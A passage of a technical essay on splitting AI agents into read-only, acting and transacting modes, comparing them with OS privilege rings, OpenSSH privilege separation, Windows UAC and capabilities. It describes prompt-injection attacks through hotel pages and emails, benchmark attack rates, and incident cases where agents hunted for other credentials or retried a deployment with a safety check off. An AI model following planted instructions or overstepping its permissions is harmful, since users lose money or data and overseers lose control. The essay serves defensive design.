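# Switching AI agents between read-only and acting modes

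## What a mode is and what it is meant to contain

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it take actions such as searching an inbox, opening a web page, editing a file or paying a bill. Many agents run in modes, which are named states that fix which actions the agent may take and, in some designs, what it can see. In a read-only mode, the agent may inspect things but should change nothing. In an acting mode, it may change files, accounts or other systems. A transacting mode is an acting mode in which it may also commit money or enter agreements. The modes are separate because most of the work in a task is inspection, which needs different permissions from the actions that cause most of the damage. The difficulty is that agents read material written by strangers and may still have it in view when they start to act.

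### The agent loop

A language model alone only produces text. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, runs its tool calls and can refuse them. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it requests a call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final answer.

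Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives a small example of this cycle. The user wants failing tests fixed. The model requests a test run, which returns three failures. It then reads the two relevant files, edits one, reruns the tests, and reports success in plain text.

The model never accesses the files itself. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes the model's reply as "a request, not a decision". When the harness refuses a call, the model receives a rejection message in place of the tool's output, and usually tries another way or reports that it could not continue. The harness can enforce a mode only between the request and its execution.

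Whatever the tools return is added to the context, which is all the text and images the model receives when it chooses its next step. Tool output stays there alongside the user's own words. In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so a web page the agent opened in step 2 is still in the context at step 40 unless the harness has compressed the conversation in between.

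### Modes as a state machine

Software makers mostly define modes by permissions. *Agentao* (2026) describes a harness for embedding agents in other programs. The harness has four modes, each with its own intended authority: read-only, workspace-write, full-access and plan. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* defines a mode more loosely, as the set of actions the coding agent Claude Code may take without asking first. Claude Code may then ask the user about an action outside that set, whereas a stricter design would block it.

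A mode is a permission set plus a context. A useful definition has to include both, because which permitted action the model picks depends on its context. Some existing systems already treat modes this way. *Harness Engineering* (2026) describes the plan mode of the coding agent OpenCode as a set of permission rules together with a reminder that the harness inserts into the context. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) presents OpenDev, a coding agent whose helper agents each start with a shortened tool list and an empty message history.

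As of January 2026, Codex's harness instead appended a message with the new permissions when the sandbox settings or approval mode changed mid-conversation, and left everything earlier in place. Bolin explains that this lets the provider reuse its earlier computation, which it can do only if the start of the prompt has not changed. This is sensible for a programmer working on trusted code, but if the agent has just read a stranger's email, the email's text stays in the prompt after the permissions change.

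A whole design is then a small state machine. *DART* (2026), a paper on how agents recover from failed steps, defines such an agent by a set of states, a set of actions, a relation that lists the legal moves, a memory and a recorded history. Modes need only a coarser version, in which most actions don't change the state. Let *A* be the set of all possible tool calls, including their arguments, so that paying a hotel $380 and paying it $3,800 are different members of *A*. Each mode *m* has a permission set *P(m)* ⊆ *A* and a context *C(m)*, and the harness runs a call *a* in mode *m* only if *a* ∈ *P(m)*. A transition, or switch between modes, has four parts (*m*, *r*, *m′*, *h*): the mode the agent leaves, the rule for who may cause the switch, the mode it enters, and the handoff, which is the information carried over. The handoff may be one line of a plan or, in a design that keeps a single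 running conversation, all of *C(m)*.

For an agent that browses, acts and transacts, the machine might look like this:

```
            user approves plan          user confirms price
 BROWSING ----------------------> ACTING ----------------------> TRANSACTING
(read-only)                         |                                |
     ^                              |                                |
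     +--------- changes made -------+----- paid, failed or expired --+
```

The return arrows take rights away again. The missing arrow matters too: nothing leads from browsing straight to transacting.

### A hotel booking

Suppose a user asks an assistant to compare the hotel offers in their email and on several web pages, put the dates in their calendar, and book one room for at most $400. A careful designer might divide the job as follows.

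| Mode | What it needs | What it should lack | What it sees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Browsing | Searching and reading email, opening hotel pages, reading the calendar | Sending email, editing the calendar, submitting forms, card details | The request and every offer, honest or not |
| Acting | Creating one calendar event | Deleting other events, inviting guests, sending email, paying | The request and the chosen dates |
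| Transacting | One payment to one named hotel, up to $400 | Opening new sites, reading email, raising the limit, paying twice | Hotel, dates, price and limit |

Some of these exclusions apply to a tool's arguments rather than to the whole tool. For example, an agent that is allowed to create calendar events and add guests can send messages to outsiders in the invitations, even if it isn't allowed to send email.

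The last column shows where an attacker could get in. Hotels write their own descriptions, and anybody can send an email. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) discuss a similar booking assistant and point out that a hotel's description could tell it to always book that hotel, to take the expensive suite when the user wanted a simple room, or to copy the user's data into the booking's comments field. Even the user's own calendar can carry an attack, because events created by other people can hide instructions in small white type.

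### Three sources of harm

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: a prompt injection, an honest mistake, overeager behaviour, or a misaligned model with a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not see the fourth in practice. A misaligned model would look much like one that an attacker had taken over to a harness, so the first three reasons are enough for thinking about modes.

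A prompt injection is text that someone plants in material an agent reads, to make the agent act against its user's wishes. It works because the model receives trusted instructions and untrusted data as one input, with nothing that reliably separates them. Nobody has a general solution. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports on a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models. At least one attack succeeded against each model.

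An agent can also make mistakes when no attacker is involved. It may think a shared resource is a disposable test copy or, in the hotel case, read 03/04 as 4 March when the hotel means 3 April.

The remaining source is a model that understands the goal but exceeds its instructions to reach it. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other credentials. In another, a deployment failed a safety check and the agent tried again with the check switched off. If a booking agent like this found no room under $400, it might pay $430 or make two payments of $215.

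A mode restricts what an agent can do, regardless of why the agent tries to do it. If browsing mode cannot send email, the agent cannot follow a planted instruction to forward the inbox, send a mistaken reply, or write the hotel a helpful note that nobody asked for. Modes are perhaps best suited to preventing overreach, provided the permissions match the limit the user cares about. A limit per payment can block a single $430 payment for a room but allow the same amount as two payments of $215, while a limit on the total can block both.

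What no permission set can catch is a wrong choice among the things it permits. Suppose a hotel's page persuades the model that a poor room at $395 is the best on offer. The calendar entry is in order, the payment is under the limit, and the user has a bad room. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, call this judgment manipulation and define the property that it breaks. Let *q* be the user's query, *d* the untrusted data and *J* the agent's decision. For any added text *δ* that has no bearing on the right answer,

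*J*(*q*, *d* ⊕ *δ*) = *J*(*q*, *d*).

Boasting in a hotel's listing should not change its ranking. They find that defences that constrain tool calls do not enforce this, because the good hotel and the bad one are both legitimate arguments to the same call. These defences also miss an accidental misreading of the dates for the same reason.

Permitted calls can also carry the wrong contents, such as passport details from an old email in the comments field of a booking. The context half of the definition helps here, because an agent in a transacting mode can't leak anything from the inbox if that mode's context never included it.

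A mode limits the damage an agent can do, and the permission set determines how tight that limit is. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues go further and require that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input cannot trigger any consequential action. A sound read-only mode meets this standard while it is active. But if the context carries over when the agent switches to acting mode, any planted text is still there when the agent gains the tools to follow its instructions. Some designs, such as the dual-LLM pattern, therefore keep untrusted text away from the model that can use the tools.

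### AgentDojo and its two measures

Much of the evidence on such defences comes from one benchmark, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which simulates an office workspace, the chat service Slack, a bank and a travel agency. It contains 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, and pairing every task with every goal in the same setting gives 629 test cases. One travel task is to reserve the cheapest top-rated hotel in London, while an attacker's goal in the same setting is to have the agent reserve the most expensive hotel in Paris. The attacker's text appears where an outsider could have put it, such as in an email or on a web page. Ordinary code then checks the final state of the simulated accounts, since a language model acting as judge might be misled by the same injection.

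Task success is the share of user tasks that the agent completes, with or without an attack under way. The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. Neither number means much alone, because an agent that does nothing has an attack success rate of zero but also completes no tasks.

One defence in the original study is close to a mode. Before reading anything untrusted, the model chooses the tools that the task requires, and the harness withholds the others. Without this filter, the main attack succeeded against OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o in 47.7% of cases when it used the correct names for the user and the model. With the filter, attack success was 7.5%. Debenedetti and colleagues attribute the improvement to a difference that modes also rely on: many user tasks only require reading, while the attacker needs to write.

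The paper describes three cases where the filter fails. In 17% of the test cases, the tools needed for the user's task were also sufficient for the attack. The filter also doesn't help when the agent has to read something before it can know which tools it needs. And if a user gives several tasks in one conversation, an injection could tell the agent to wait for a task that brings the right tools. The hotel booking is open to this last attack because the user's task requires the payment tool, which a dishonest hotel could exploit. The planted text only has to stay in the context until the agent enters transacting mode.

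Another reason to be cautious about low attack success rates on AgentDojo is that its stock attacks are fixed, while real attackers adapt. In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, new attacks developed against a Claude model from October 2024 raised the success rate from 11% to 81%. Trying each attack 25 times instead of once raised the average success rate across five attacker goals from 57% to 80%.

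*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) automated the adjustment by having a language model rewrite injections based on which ones had worked. A filter that had blocked every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini then let 28.0% through. Five defences had kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero on that model, but only Progent, which restricts tool calls by explicit policy, held up against the rewritten ones. That favours permissions over detection, though it is one result on a small, old model. Attacks also succeeded far more often when the user named no action and left the agent to do whatever the material called for. Such requests are a problem for modes too, because nobody can define narrow permissions for a task the user has not specified. The hotel request is easier to handle because it names the actions and leaves only the details to depend on the offers.

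Attack success also depends on how the planted text reaches the model. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, gave 13 models the same planted text in either a tool's output or its description. Attacks on Gemini-3-Flash succeeded 8.8% of the time through the output and 74.6% through the description. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 54.9% through the output and 6.8% through the description. A low attack success rate through tool outputs therefore does not show that a browsing mode is safe when it includes tools described by strangers.

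### Questions for a design with modes

Each part of the state machine can fail separately when an attacker controls what the agent reads:

- What counts as read-only, given that merely opening a web page sends a request to somebody else's server?
- What enforces the mode, and can the agent get around it?
- Who may cause the switch into acting, and does that person or program see enough to judge?
- When the agent goes back to browsing, are its rights really gone, or does some login, approval or background process live on?
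- What does the handoff carry, and could an attacker have written part of it?

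## Privilege rings in operating systems

An operating system has to run programs its makers have never seen without letting those programs damage the machine or each other. It runs them in a restricted mode, where they must request anything dangerous from the kernel, the core of the operating system, which can reach all memory and devices. An agent's harness plays a similar role for the model, which can also only make requests. Operating systems have worked this way for more than fifty years, so there is a long record of how the boundary between programs and the kernel fails and what makes it hold.

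### From eight rings to two

A processor in kernel mode carries out any instruction. In user mode, it blocks instructions that control devices or change which memory a program can reach. The time-sharing system Multics generalised these two modes into nested levels called protection rings. *A Hardware Architecture for Implementing Protection Rings* (Schroeder and Saltzer, 1972) describes a processor that enforced eight rings, numbered 0 to 7. Each ring had all the permissions of the higher-numbered rings, so ring 0 had the most. If *P(m)* is the permission set of ring *m*, then *P(m)* ⊆ *P(n)* whenever *m* > *n*.

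A running program could move to a higher-numbered ring at any time, because it could only lose rights by doing so. To gain rights, it had to call a gate, one of a fixed list of entry points into the more privileged code. Without gates, a caller could have skipped a security check by jumping to the instruction after it.

Multics ran its basic supervisor, the equivalent of a kernel, in ring 0, tasks such as accounting in ring 1 and ordinary programs in ring 4. Rings 2 and 3 were free for protected services that users wrote for one another. A user could run a borrowed program in ring 5, with access to only the data it needed. Ring 6 had no access to the supervisor, so a grading program in ring 4 could run students' programs there and control them.

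Few systems kept so many levels, partly because switching between them was slow. On the first Multics machine, each crossing between rings needed help from supervisor software, so the designers began with two supervisor rings and one user ring, and for a while merged the two supervisor rings. To avoid slow crossings, they also put code in the supervisor that did not need to be there. For example, the whole package that controlled typewriter terminals ran with maximum privilege, though only two small parts of it required protection.

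Nested rings cannot protect two programs from each other, because the one in the lower-numbered ring always has all the rights of the other. Unix instead runs each program in its own process, with its own memory, and the kernel keeps the processes apart. Two privilege levels are then enough for most purposes. Intel's x86 processors later offered four rings, but their memory pages distinguish only between supervisor and user, and most operating systems use only the innermost and outermost rings.

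### One system call, step by step

A system call is a program's request for a service from the kernel. For example, an email program makes a system call to read 4,096 bytes from a file it has open.

1. The program puts the number of the "read" service in a register, along with the arguments: which open file, how many bytes, and where in memory to put them. It then executes a special instruction.
2. The processor switches to kernel mode and jumps to an address that the kernel chose when the machine started. The program has no say in where it lands.
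3. The kernel checks that the service exists, that the program has the file open for reading, and that the destination lies in the program's own memory.
4. The kernel fetches the data and copies it to the destination.
5. The processor returns to user mode, and the program continues from the instruction after its request.

The check on the destination is easy to overlook. Without it, a program that cannot write to kernel memory could pass an address there as the destination, and the kernel would overwrite its own memory for the program.

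Multics had an elegant answer to this. Each pointer carried a ring number, and the processor checked an access with the rights of the least privileged ring that could have influenced the address. If the code was running in ring *r* and the address depended on items from rings *r₁* to *rₖ*, the processor used

effective ring = max(*r*, *r₁*, …, *rₖ*).

A ring 0 procedure that followed a pointer from a ring 4 program had only ring 4's rights for that access. The calculation of those rights also took into account any ring that could have altered a stored pointer, whether or not it had.

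### How the boundary has failed

Modern kernels mostly make these checks in software, and programmers get them wrong. A typical mistake is to reject lengths above a maximum but not negative ones. A negative length passes the check, and later code treats it as a huge positive number. FreeBSD, a Unix-like system, issued a security advisory for an error of this kind in August 2002.

A correct check can still fail if the data changes before the kernel or a privileged program uses it. *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit* (Dean and Hu, 2004) examines a well-known Unix case, the call that tells a privileged program whether its user may access a file. After the call approves a file name, an attacker can make the name point to a different file before the program opens it. For system call arguments in memory, the usual remedy is to copy them into the kernel first, then check and use only that copy.

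Meltdown was a different sort of failure because it didn't depend on a bug in the kernel's code. Processors protect kernel memory with a supervisor bit, which determines whether user programs may access a page. Operating systems used to keep the whole kernel mapped into every program's address space, protected by this bit, because that made system calls faster. *Meltdown* (Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues, 2018) showed that a user program could read that memory anyway on Intel processors going back to at least 2010.

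The attack works because processors start later instructions before finishing earlier ones. The program tries to load a forbidden byte and uses its value to pick one of 256 pages in its own memory. The processor then detects the violation and discards the results, but the page it accessed remains in the cache, a small and fast memory. The program times a read from each page to determine which one was accessed, which gives the value of the byte. In the researchers' toy example, the value was 84, and only page 84 was fast to read.

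Lipp and colleagues read kernel memory, including other programs' data, at up to 503 KB per second. The attacker had to be running code on the machine already and could only read, but that was enough to expose passwords. The fix, KAISER, was originally a defence against a lesser leak. *A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* (2020) describes the fix as essentially removing the kernel from each process's address space, which leaves the attack nothing to reach. KAISER did not end this class of attack. In *Fallout* (2019), Minkin, Moghimi and colleagues used the processor's store buffer to recover data that the kernel had recently written.

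### OpenSSH and privilege separation

One way to limit the harm from such flaws is to run less code with high privileges. OpenSSH is a server program that lets people log in to a computer remotely. It needs the rights of root, the Unix superuser, for a few operations, but it used to run all its code as root, including the code that parsed data from strangers. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, split it into a small privileged process, the monitor, and an unprivileged child that handles all network traffic.

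The monitor is a state machine, and the requests it accepts depend on its state. At first the child may request only the parameters of a key exchange and a signature on it. After that it may only check whether a user name is valid, and then it may submit passwords or other proofs of identity. If the child makes a request that the monitor's current state does not allow, the monitor shuts down. The child can request signatures but never receives the server's signing key, which would be more useful to an attacker.

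The monitor decides whether a login has succeeded. If it has, the child exports its state, including session keys and buffered network data, and exits. The monitor then starts a new process that has the logged-in user's rights and loads the state. The privileged monitor does not unpack the exported state, so corrupted data in it cannot harm the monitor.

Provos and colleagues examined five serious flaws in OpenSSH or its libraries. Three would have let an attacker become root without logging in: an integer overflow in packet-processing code, a memory error in the zlib compression library, and a bug in challenge-response login. With privilege separation, an attacker who exploited either of the first two would have controlled only the unprivileged child process, and they say that privilege separation also prevents the third. The other two flaws, in the code for channels and for Kerberos tickets,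 let a logged-in user become root. With privilege separation, that user would have gained no additional rights.

This argument is based on where the flawed code ran, and the paper does not report rerunning the attacks. It is still fairly convincing, because some of the flaws were unknown when the system was built, and no audit of OpenSSH's own code could have found the zlib error.

Adding privilege separation to OpenSSH meant changing about 950 of 44,000 lines and adding some 3,000. A login with compression then took 0.777 seconds instead of 0.775, and 68% of the code, including libraries, ran without privileges. OpenSSH later made the separation mandatory, according to its README on the feature.

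The design assumes that the kernel's system call interface is secure. A hijacked child process can still connect to machines on the local network that trust the server, though later sandboxes such as Capsicum limit this.

### Giving up privileges for good

OpenSSH's monitor keeps its privileges for the whole session. Many other Unix programs start with extra privileges and are supposed to drop them before doing anything risky, which is surprisingly hard to do correctly. A Unix process has three user IDs. The real ID is normally that of the user who started it, the effective ID determines what it may do, and the saved ID is one it can switch back to. To drop privileges temporarily, a process changes its effective ID to an unprivileged one but keeps the privileged ID as its saved ID. To drop them permanently, it must remove the privileged ID from all three.

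*Setuid Demystified* (Chen, Wagner and Dean, 2002) showed how easily programmers confuse giving up privileges temporarily with giving them up permanently. The standard setuid call sometimes changes all three of a process's user IDs (real, effective and saved) and sometimes only the effective one, and it reports success either way. The mail program sendmail used setuid to give up root rights permanently. Because of a bug in Linux, a malicious user could make the call leave root in the saved ID. Anyone who then took over sendmail could become root again.

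Sendmail's developers responded by no longer giving the program root rights. Instead, it ran as a member of a group that could write to the mail queue, and it dropped that membership with the equivalent call for groups. But that call clears the saved group only for a process with root rights. Because sendmail no longer had them, it could regain the group membership after dropping it.

Chen and colleagues recommend checking every ID after dropping a privilege, then trying to regain the privilege to confirm that the attempt fails. Tsafrir, da Silva and Wagner (2008) pointed out in *The Murky Issue of Changing Process Identity* that their procedure overlooked supplementary groups, which are additional group memberships that also grant access. They also looked for a new example of the original mistake and found one in the first program they examined, the mail server Exim.

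### User Account Control in Windows

Windows has a similar mechanism for people who use administrator accounts for everyday work. User Account Control (UAC), which Microsoft introduced with Windows Vista, gives each of these users two linked access tokens, which are records of what a process may do. Most programs run with the limited token. When a program needs more privileges, Windows prompts the user for approval and then runs it with the administrator token.

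Both tokens belong to the same account, which Google Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, considers the main weakness of the design. Limited and privileged programs share files and settings, so malware with limited rights can alter something a privileged program later relies on. Microsoft soon reclassified UAC from a security boundary to a security feature, which meant fixing bypasses was no longer a priority. Cybersecurity News' *Windows 11 Administrator Protection* quotes Microsoft calling UAC "more of a defense-in-depth feature".

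To show fewer User Account Control (UAC) prompts, Microsoft let selected Windows 7 programs gain administrator rights without asking, and attackers found ways to repurpose those programs. A public collection now lists 81 techniques for getting past UAC, some of which still work. The prompts also identify the program requesting the rights but do not necessarily tell the user what it will do with them. Approval prompts from AI agents have the same problem, and users also tire of answering them.

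Microsoft's replacement, Administrator Protection, uses a hidden second account with its own files and settings. In documentation from April 2026, Microsoft describes it as a security boundary and says it will fix reported flaws. The user approves each elevation, and Windows destroys the administrator token when the process ends.

Google Project Zero found nine ways around Windows Administrator Protection, all of which Microsoft has fixed. In a second post, Google Project Zero (2026) traced five of them to an exception for accessibility software that dated from the original User Account Control (UAC). Another came from an improvement over UAC, which ran all administrator programs in one login session. Administrator Protection creates a new session for each elevation, so an attacker could create the session's table of drive letters before Windows did and redirect the privileged program to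 other files. This wasn't possible under UAC because Windows had already set up the shared session's table by the time an attacker's code ran.

Microsoft released the feature in October 2025 and disabled it by December because of a compatibility problem. It was close to general release in September 2026, according to CHIP Online's *Windows 11'de “yönetici” olmak artık eskisi gibi çalışmayacak* (2026).

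### Where the analogy with agents breaks

An agent's model can be treated as a user program, its harness as the kernel and its tool calls as system calls. But hardware protects a kernel from the programs it serves, and many harnesses have no comparable protection. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined agents that run on a person's own computer, such as OpenClaw. The code that builds prompts, parses the model's replies, loads plug-ins and checks permissions all runs with the full rights of the user who started it. These agents have "no internal privilege boundary" to contain a fault in any one part, much like OpenSSH before privilege separation.

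That is a description of how these agents are built, not a measured result, but faults are certainly common. Zhang and colleagues collected 446 published security advisories for OpenClaw alone. They describe how a harmless plug-in can become a risk if the loader runs its setup code before the permission check, and how a sandbox fails if the harness resolves a file path outside it. Developers can fix such faults with ordinary engineering, including privilege separation like OpenSSH's.

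Separating instructions from data is a harder problem. A correctly working kernel never treats the contents of a user's file as its own instructions. Bugs can break this rule, but hardware helps enforce it by refusing to run anything in memory marked as non-executable. A model's context has no such marking. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares relying on a model's training to building memory protection on a non-executable bit that works only some of the time. If a model resisted 99% of attacks and each attempt were independent, an attacker with 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

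A designer also can't forbid the model to follow anything it reads, because an agent can't use a tool unless the tool's documentation influences it. Christodorescu and colleagues compare this to programs that load new code while running. Web browsers manage the risk of loading new code by tracking which site each script came from and confining it accordingly. Agents usually have no reliable record of where an instruction came from.

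A mode switch also differs from a system call, in which the kernel does the privileged work and the program never gains any rights. An agent that enters acting mode with its context intact is more like a setuid program, because the agent itself gains rights while the same material stays in memory. OpenSSH ends the old process when the rights change, though it carries some state across. This is fairly safe because the person who could have tampered with that state has just logged in and could use the account anyway. In the hotel booking, by contrast, the hotel writes part of the context but the rights belong to the user.

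### Lessons for agent modes

The parts of the kernel design that do not require understanding text also work well for agents. A harness can fix the list of requests that each mode accepts and can itself determine when a transition has happened, as OpenSSH's monitor does. It can also use the same copy of the data that it checked. If a user confirms a room at $380, the payment should use that stored price, not the price on the hotel's page a minute later.

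Meltdown is a good argument for removing information instead of forbidding its use. Operating systems kept the kernel mapped in every process to save time, and Codex likewise saves time by leaving earlier text in the prompt when permissions change.

When an agent leaves acting mode, the harness should revoke its acting rights and then test that they are gone. It can attempt an action that should now fail, such as creating a calendar event, and stop the agent if the action succeeds. As with Windows User Account Control (UAC), shared files also need checking, because a browsing mode that can write to a settings file may be able to influence the acting mode that reads it.

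The Multics rule for pointers is harder to apply to agents. For a payment, it would limit each argument to the authority of the least trusted source that could have influenced it. This works when the harness can trace where an argument came from. But once a model has read the user's request and ten hotel pages in one context, any of those pages could have influenced anything it writes, so the rule would give every call only the authority of an untrusted page. The rule is more useful in dual-LLM designs, where the model that chooses the actions never reads those pages.

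Rings don't suit agent modes because the most privileged ring can do everything that the others can. In the hotel example, the browsing and transacting modes each have rights that the other must lack, so neither permission set contains the other. Schroeder and Saltzer recognised that rings were a restricted form of domains, which are sets of rights that need not be nested. They left domains aside because nobody yet knew how to make them economical and simple enough.

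## Capabilities and the confused deputy

Schroeder and Saltzer set domains aside in 1972, but a way of describing them already existed. In 1966 Dennis and Van Horn of MIT outlined an operating system in which each running computation has a list of the things it may use. According to *Early Capability Architectures*, they were the first to call the entries capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable reference that names an object and carries the right to use it. For example, a capability might let a computation read a block of memory but not write to it.

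The operating system keeps the list of capabilities, and the program refers to an entry by its number. A request to write to item 4 works only if item 4 exists and includes the right to write. Two lists can overlap without either containing the other, as the browsing and transacting modes of the hotel booking require.

Most systems store permissions with the object instead. Each file has an access list of who may read or write it. When a program asks for a file by name, the operating system checks the program's identity against that list. Access lists and capabilities can record the same permissions. In a table with a row for each program and a column for each object, an access list is a column and a capability list is a row. But when a program requests a file under an access list, the file's name can come from anyone and the permission comes from the program's own identity, whereas a capability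 provides the name and the permission together.

### The compiler that overwrote the bills

Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, tells a "nearly true story" about why this matters. The timesharing company Tymshare had a compiler in a directory called SYSX. The compiler recorded statistics in a file there called STAT, so the operating system let it write to any file in SYSX. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named BILL, a file in SYSX that held the company's billing information. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

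The identity check gave the right answer to the wrong question. This was the genuine compiler, and Tymshare had given it that permission on purpose. But the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and the check did not distinguish them. If *U* is the set of files the user may write and *H* the set of files in SYSX, the operating system allowed a write to file *f* whenever

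*f* ∈ *U* ∪ *H*.

The compiler should have written debugging output only to files the user had permission to write to, and used its own permission only for the statistics. The compiler had permission to write to BILL, but the user didn't. Hardy calls a program a confused deputy when someone tricks it into using its own authority on behalf of a person who lacks it.

Adding checks to the compiler would not have helped much. The compiler could not refuse to write outside the user's directory, because people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could not refuse to write to SYSX, because some users had legitimate access to it. A rule protecting only BILL would have left other sensitive files, including STAT, exposed. Tymshare's general rules for opening a file grew to contain fourteen "ands" and "ors".

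Tymshare then tried a new system call, similar to a mode switch, that let the compiler choose which of its two authorities to use. A request to open BILL with the user's authority would then fail. But some programs needed more than two authorities, and some authorities had nothing to do with files. An agent's designer would have the same problem if they had to add a mode for every person the agent is allowed to email.

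In a capability system, the compiler holds a capability to write to STAT, and the user passes it another for the debugging file. A user who isn't allowed to write to BILL has no capability for that file to pass, even if they know its name, so the compiler doesn't have to check the user's permissions.

### Capsicum and the one-way switch

*Capsicum* (Watson, Anderson and colleagues, 2010) brought capabilities to FreeBSD. An ordinary Unix program has ambient authority, meaning it can use anything its user can, just by naming it. Under Capsicum, a program can enter capability mode, where it can no longer open files by their global names. It can use only the file descriptors (references to open files and connections) that it already holds or that another process passes to it. Each descriptor can carry some or all of about 60 rights, and a program that makes a new capability from an old one can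 remove rights but not add them.

A process cannot leave capability mode, because the kernel sets a flag on it that no call can clear and that every child process inherits. This rules out the sendmail problem, in which a program regained rights it had supposedly dropped. A browsing agent built this way could never turn itself into the acting agent. The harness would have to start a new process for acting or pass the existing one an extra capability.

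A process that enters the mode keeps the access it already has. Watson and colleagues sandboxed tcpdump, a tool that displays network traffic, with a two-line change. They found that it could still read the user's key presses, because it had inherited full access to the terminal. It could also no longer look up domain names, because a library didn't try to open a settings file until after the switch. They fixed both faults, but an agent that changes mode partway through a task could easily have the same ones, keeping access from before the switch and lacking access that it needs only later.

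The kernel also has to apply the restriction to every system call. FreeBSD's *sigqueue(2) missing capability mode restriction* (2026) reports that one call had lacked the check since Capsicum's introduction in 2011. A hijacked process in capability mode could use that call to stop the same user's other programs. FreeBSD's *copy_file_range insufficient capability rights check* (2023) describes another call that checked for the rights to read and write but not for the right to choose a position in the file. Both errors were in the code rather than in the idea of an irreversible mode, but the first lasted fifteen years in a well-studied system.

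### Who chooses the recipient?

Suppose the user also wants the agent to email the hotel dates to a travelling companion, so the designer adds email to the acting mode. If the mode permits the tool as a whole, its permission set contains a call for every recipient *r* and every message *b*:

{send(*r*, *b*) : any *r*, any *b*} ⊆ *P*(acting).

Planted text on a hotel's page tells the agent to send the dates to a different address. The harness checks whether acting mode allows sending email, which it does. The agent is now in the compiler's position, using the user's authority on a target named by a stranger.

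A capability would fix the recipient before the agent reads any offers. The harness would take the companion's address from the user's request and store it as entry 1 in a table outside the context. The email tool would then accept an entry number instead of an address. If planted text persuaded the model to write "entry 7", the call would fail because the table has no such entry. The table should contain only the recipients for this task, because if it held the user's whole address book, an attacker could still get the email sent to the wrong person in it.

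Popular agent frameworks do not do this by default. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined whether frameworks use ordinary code to check the actual values in a model's tool call before the call takes effect, and to block the call if the check fails. The audit covered the public source code of LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment service. The paper's "capability gates" are lists of the tools a model may use, a looser sense of "capability" than Dennis and Van Horn's.

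LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit all had such gates, but none checked the model's values against a policy by default. LangChain finds the tool that the model named, usually checks that the input has the right format, and runs it. LlamaIndex confirms that the tool exists and runs it with the model's arguments. Stripe's toolkit restricts the kinds of action available and works with a restricted key, but within those limits it forwards whatever amount, currency and customer the model supplies. Developers can add their own approval steps. Stripe's remote service may make further checks, which the audit did not cover.

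In a test on a simulated payment system, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed tool call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's, and LangChain ran it. Mellafe Zuvic's own control, ScopeGate, refused the same call because the account was not on an allowlist written by the operator. ScopeGate also blocked all 48 prepared bypass attempts and all 29 unauthorised calls from an attacking model that tried again after learning why each call was refused.

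An earlier version of ScopeGate mistakenly accepted "not a number", a special value in computer arithmetic, as an amount because that value is not greater than any limit. The corrected version requires a finite number within the allowed range.

ScopeGate refused none of ten legitimate calls, but ten calls are a small test of whether people could work with it. Its bigger limitation is that the operator must know the acceptable accounts in advance, as a merchant knows its own payout account. The user who wants a hotel doesn't yet know whom to pay.

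### The same request under different permissions

In most tests of agents, each defence faces a different set of model outputs, so luck can affect the comparison. Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, removed this problem by recording one request from a model that had read planted text, then replaying that exact request under four authorisation schemes. One scheme used a broad credential, and the other three limited the agent to the actions and resources its task required. The experiment covered 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, email and payments, with ten trials per scenario for each of five small models.

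The models made 2,054 requests outside the user's task after reading the planted text. The broad credential let 1,649 of them run, and the rest failed for unrelated reasons. The three narrower schemes let none run, without refusing any request that the task permitted. Hagverdiyev points out that a correctly enforced limit should let none through. The more informative result is that these models were often fooled, and whether that caused harm depended only on their permissions.

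The researcher supplied the correct permissions for each scenario, so the experiment does not show that anybody can write them for real tasks. The permissions also covered only the action and the resource. In an earlier pilot, an agent paid a legitimate bill twice, and the permissions allowed it.

A smaller trial used six AgentDojo tasks and one of the models. The benchmark recorded a successful attack in 11 of 24 runs with the broad credential and in none of the 24 with the narrow one. The agent completed the user's task in only five runs with the broad credential and six with the narrow one, so the trial provides little evidence about the effect on useful work.

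### CapScope

A coding agent's task changes with every request, so an operator can't prepare a list for it. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, have a language model propose the permissions before it has read the contents of any file. Their system, CapScope, works in four steps:

1. A model receives the user's request and the names of the project's files. It predicts which files the task must read or change and which commands it must run.
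2. Ordinary code checks this prediction and freezes it as the maximum authority for the whole task.
3. The main agent delegates work to helper agents, and each helper receives only part of that authority.
4. The harness checks every tool call against the permissions of the agent that made it.

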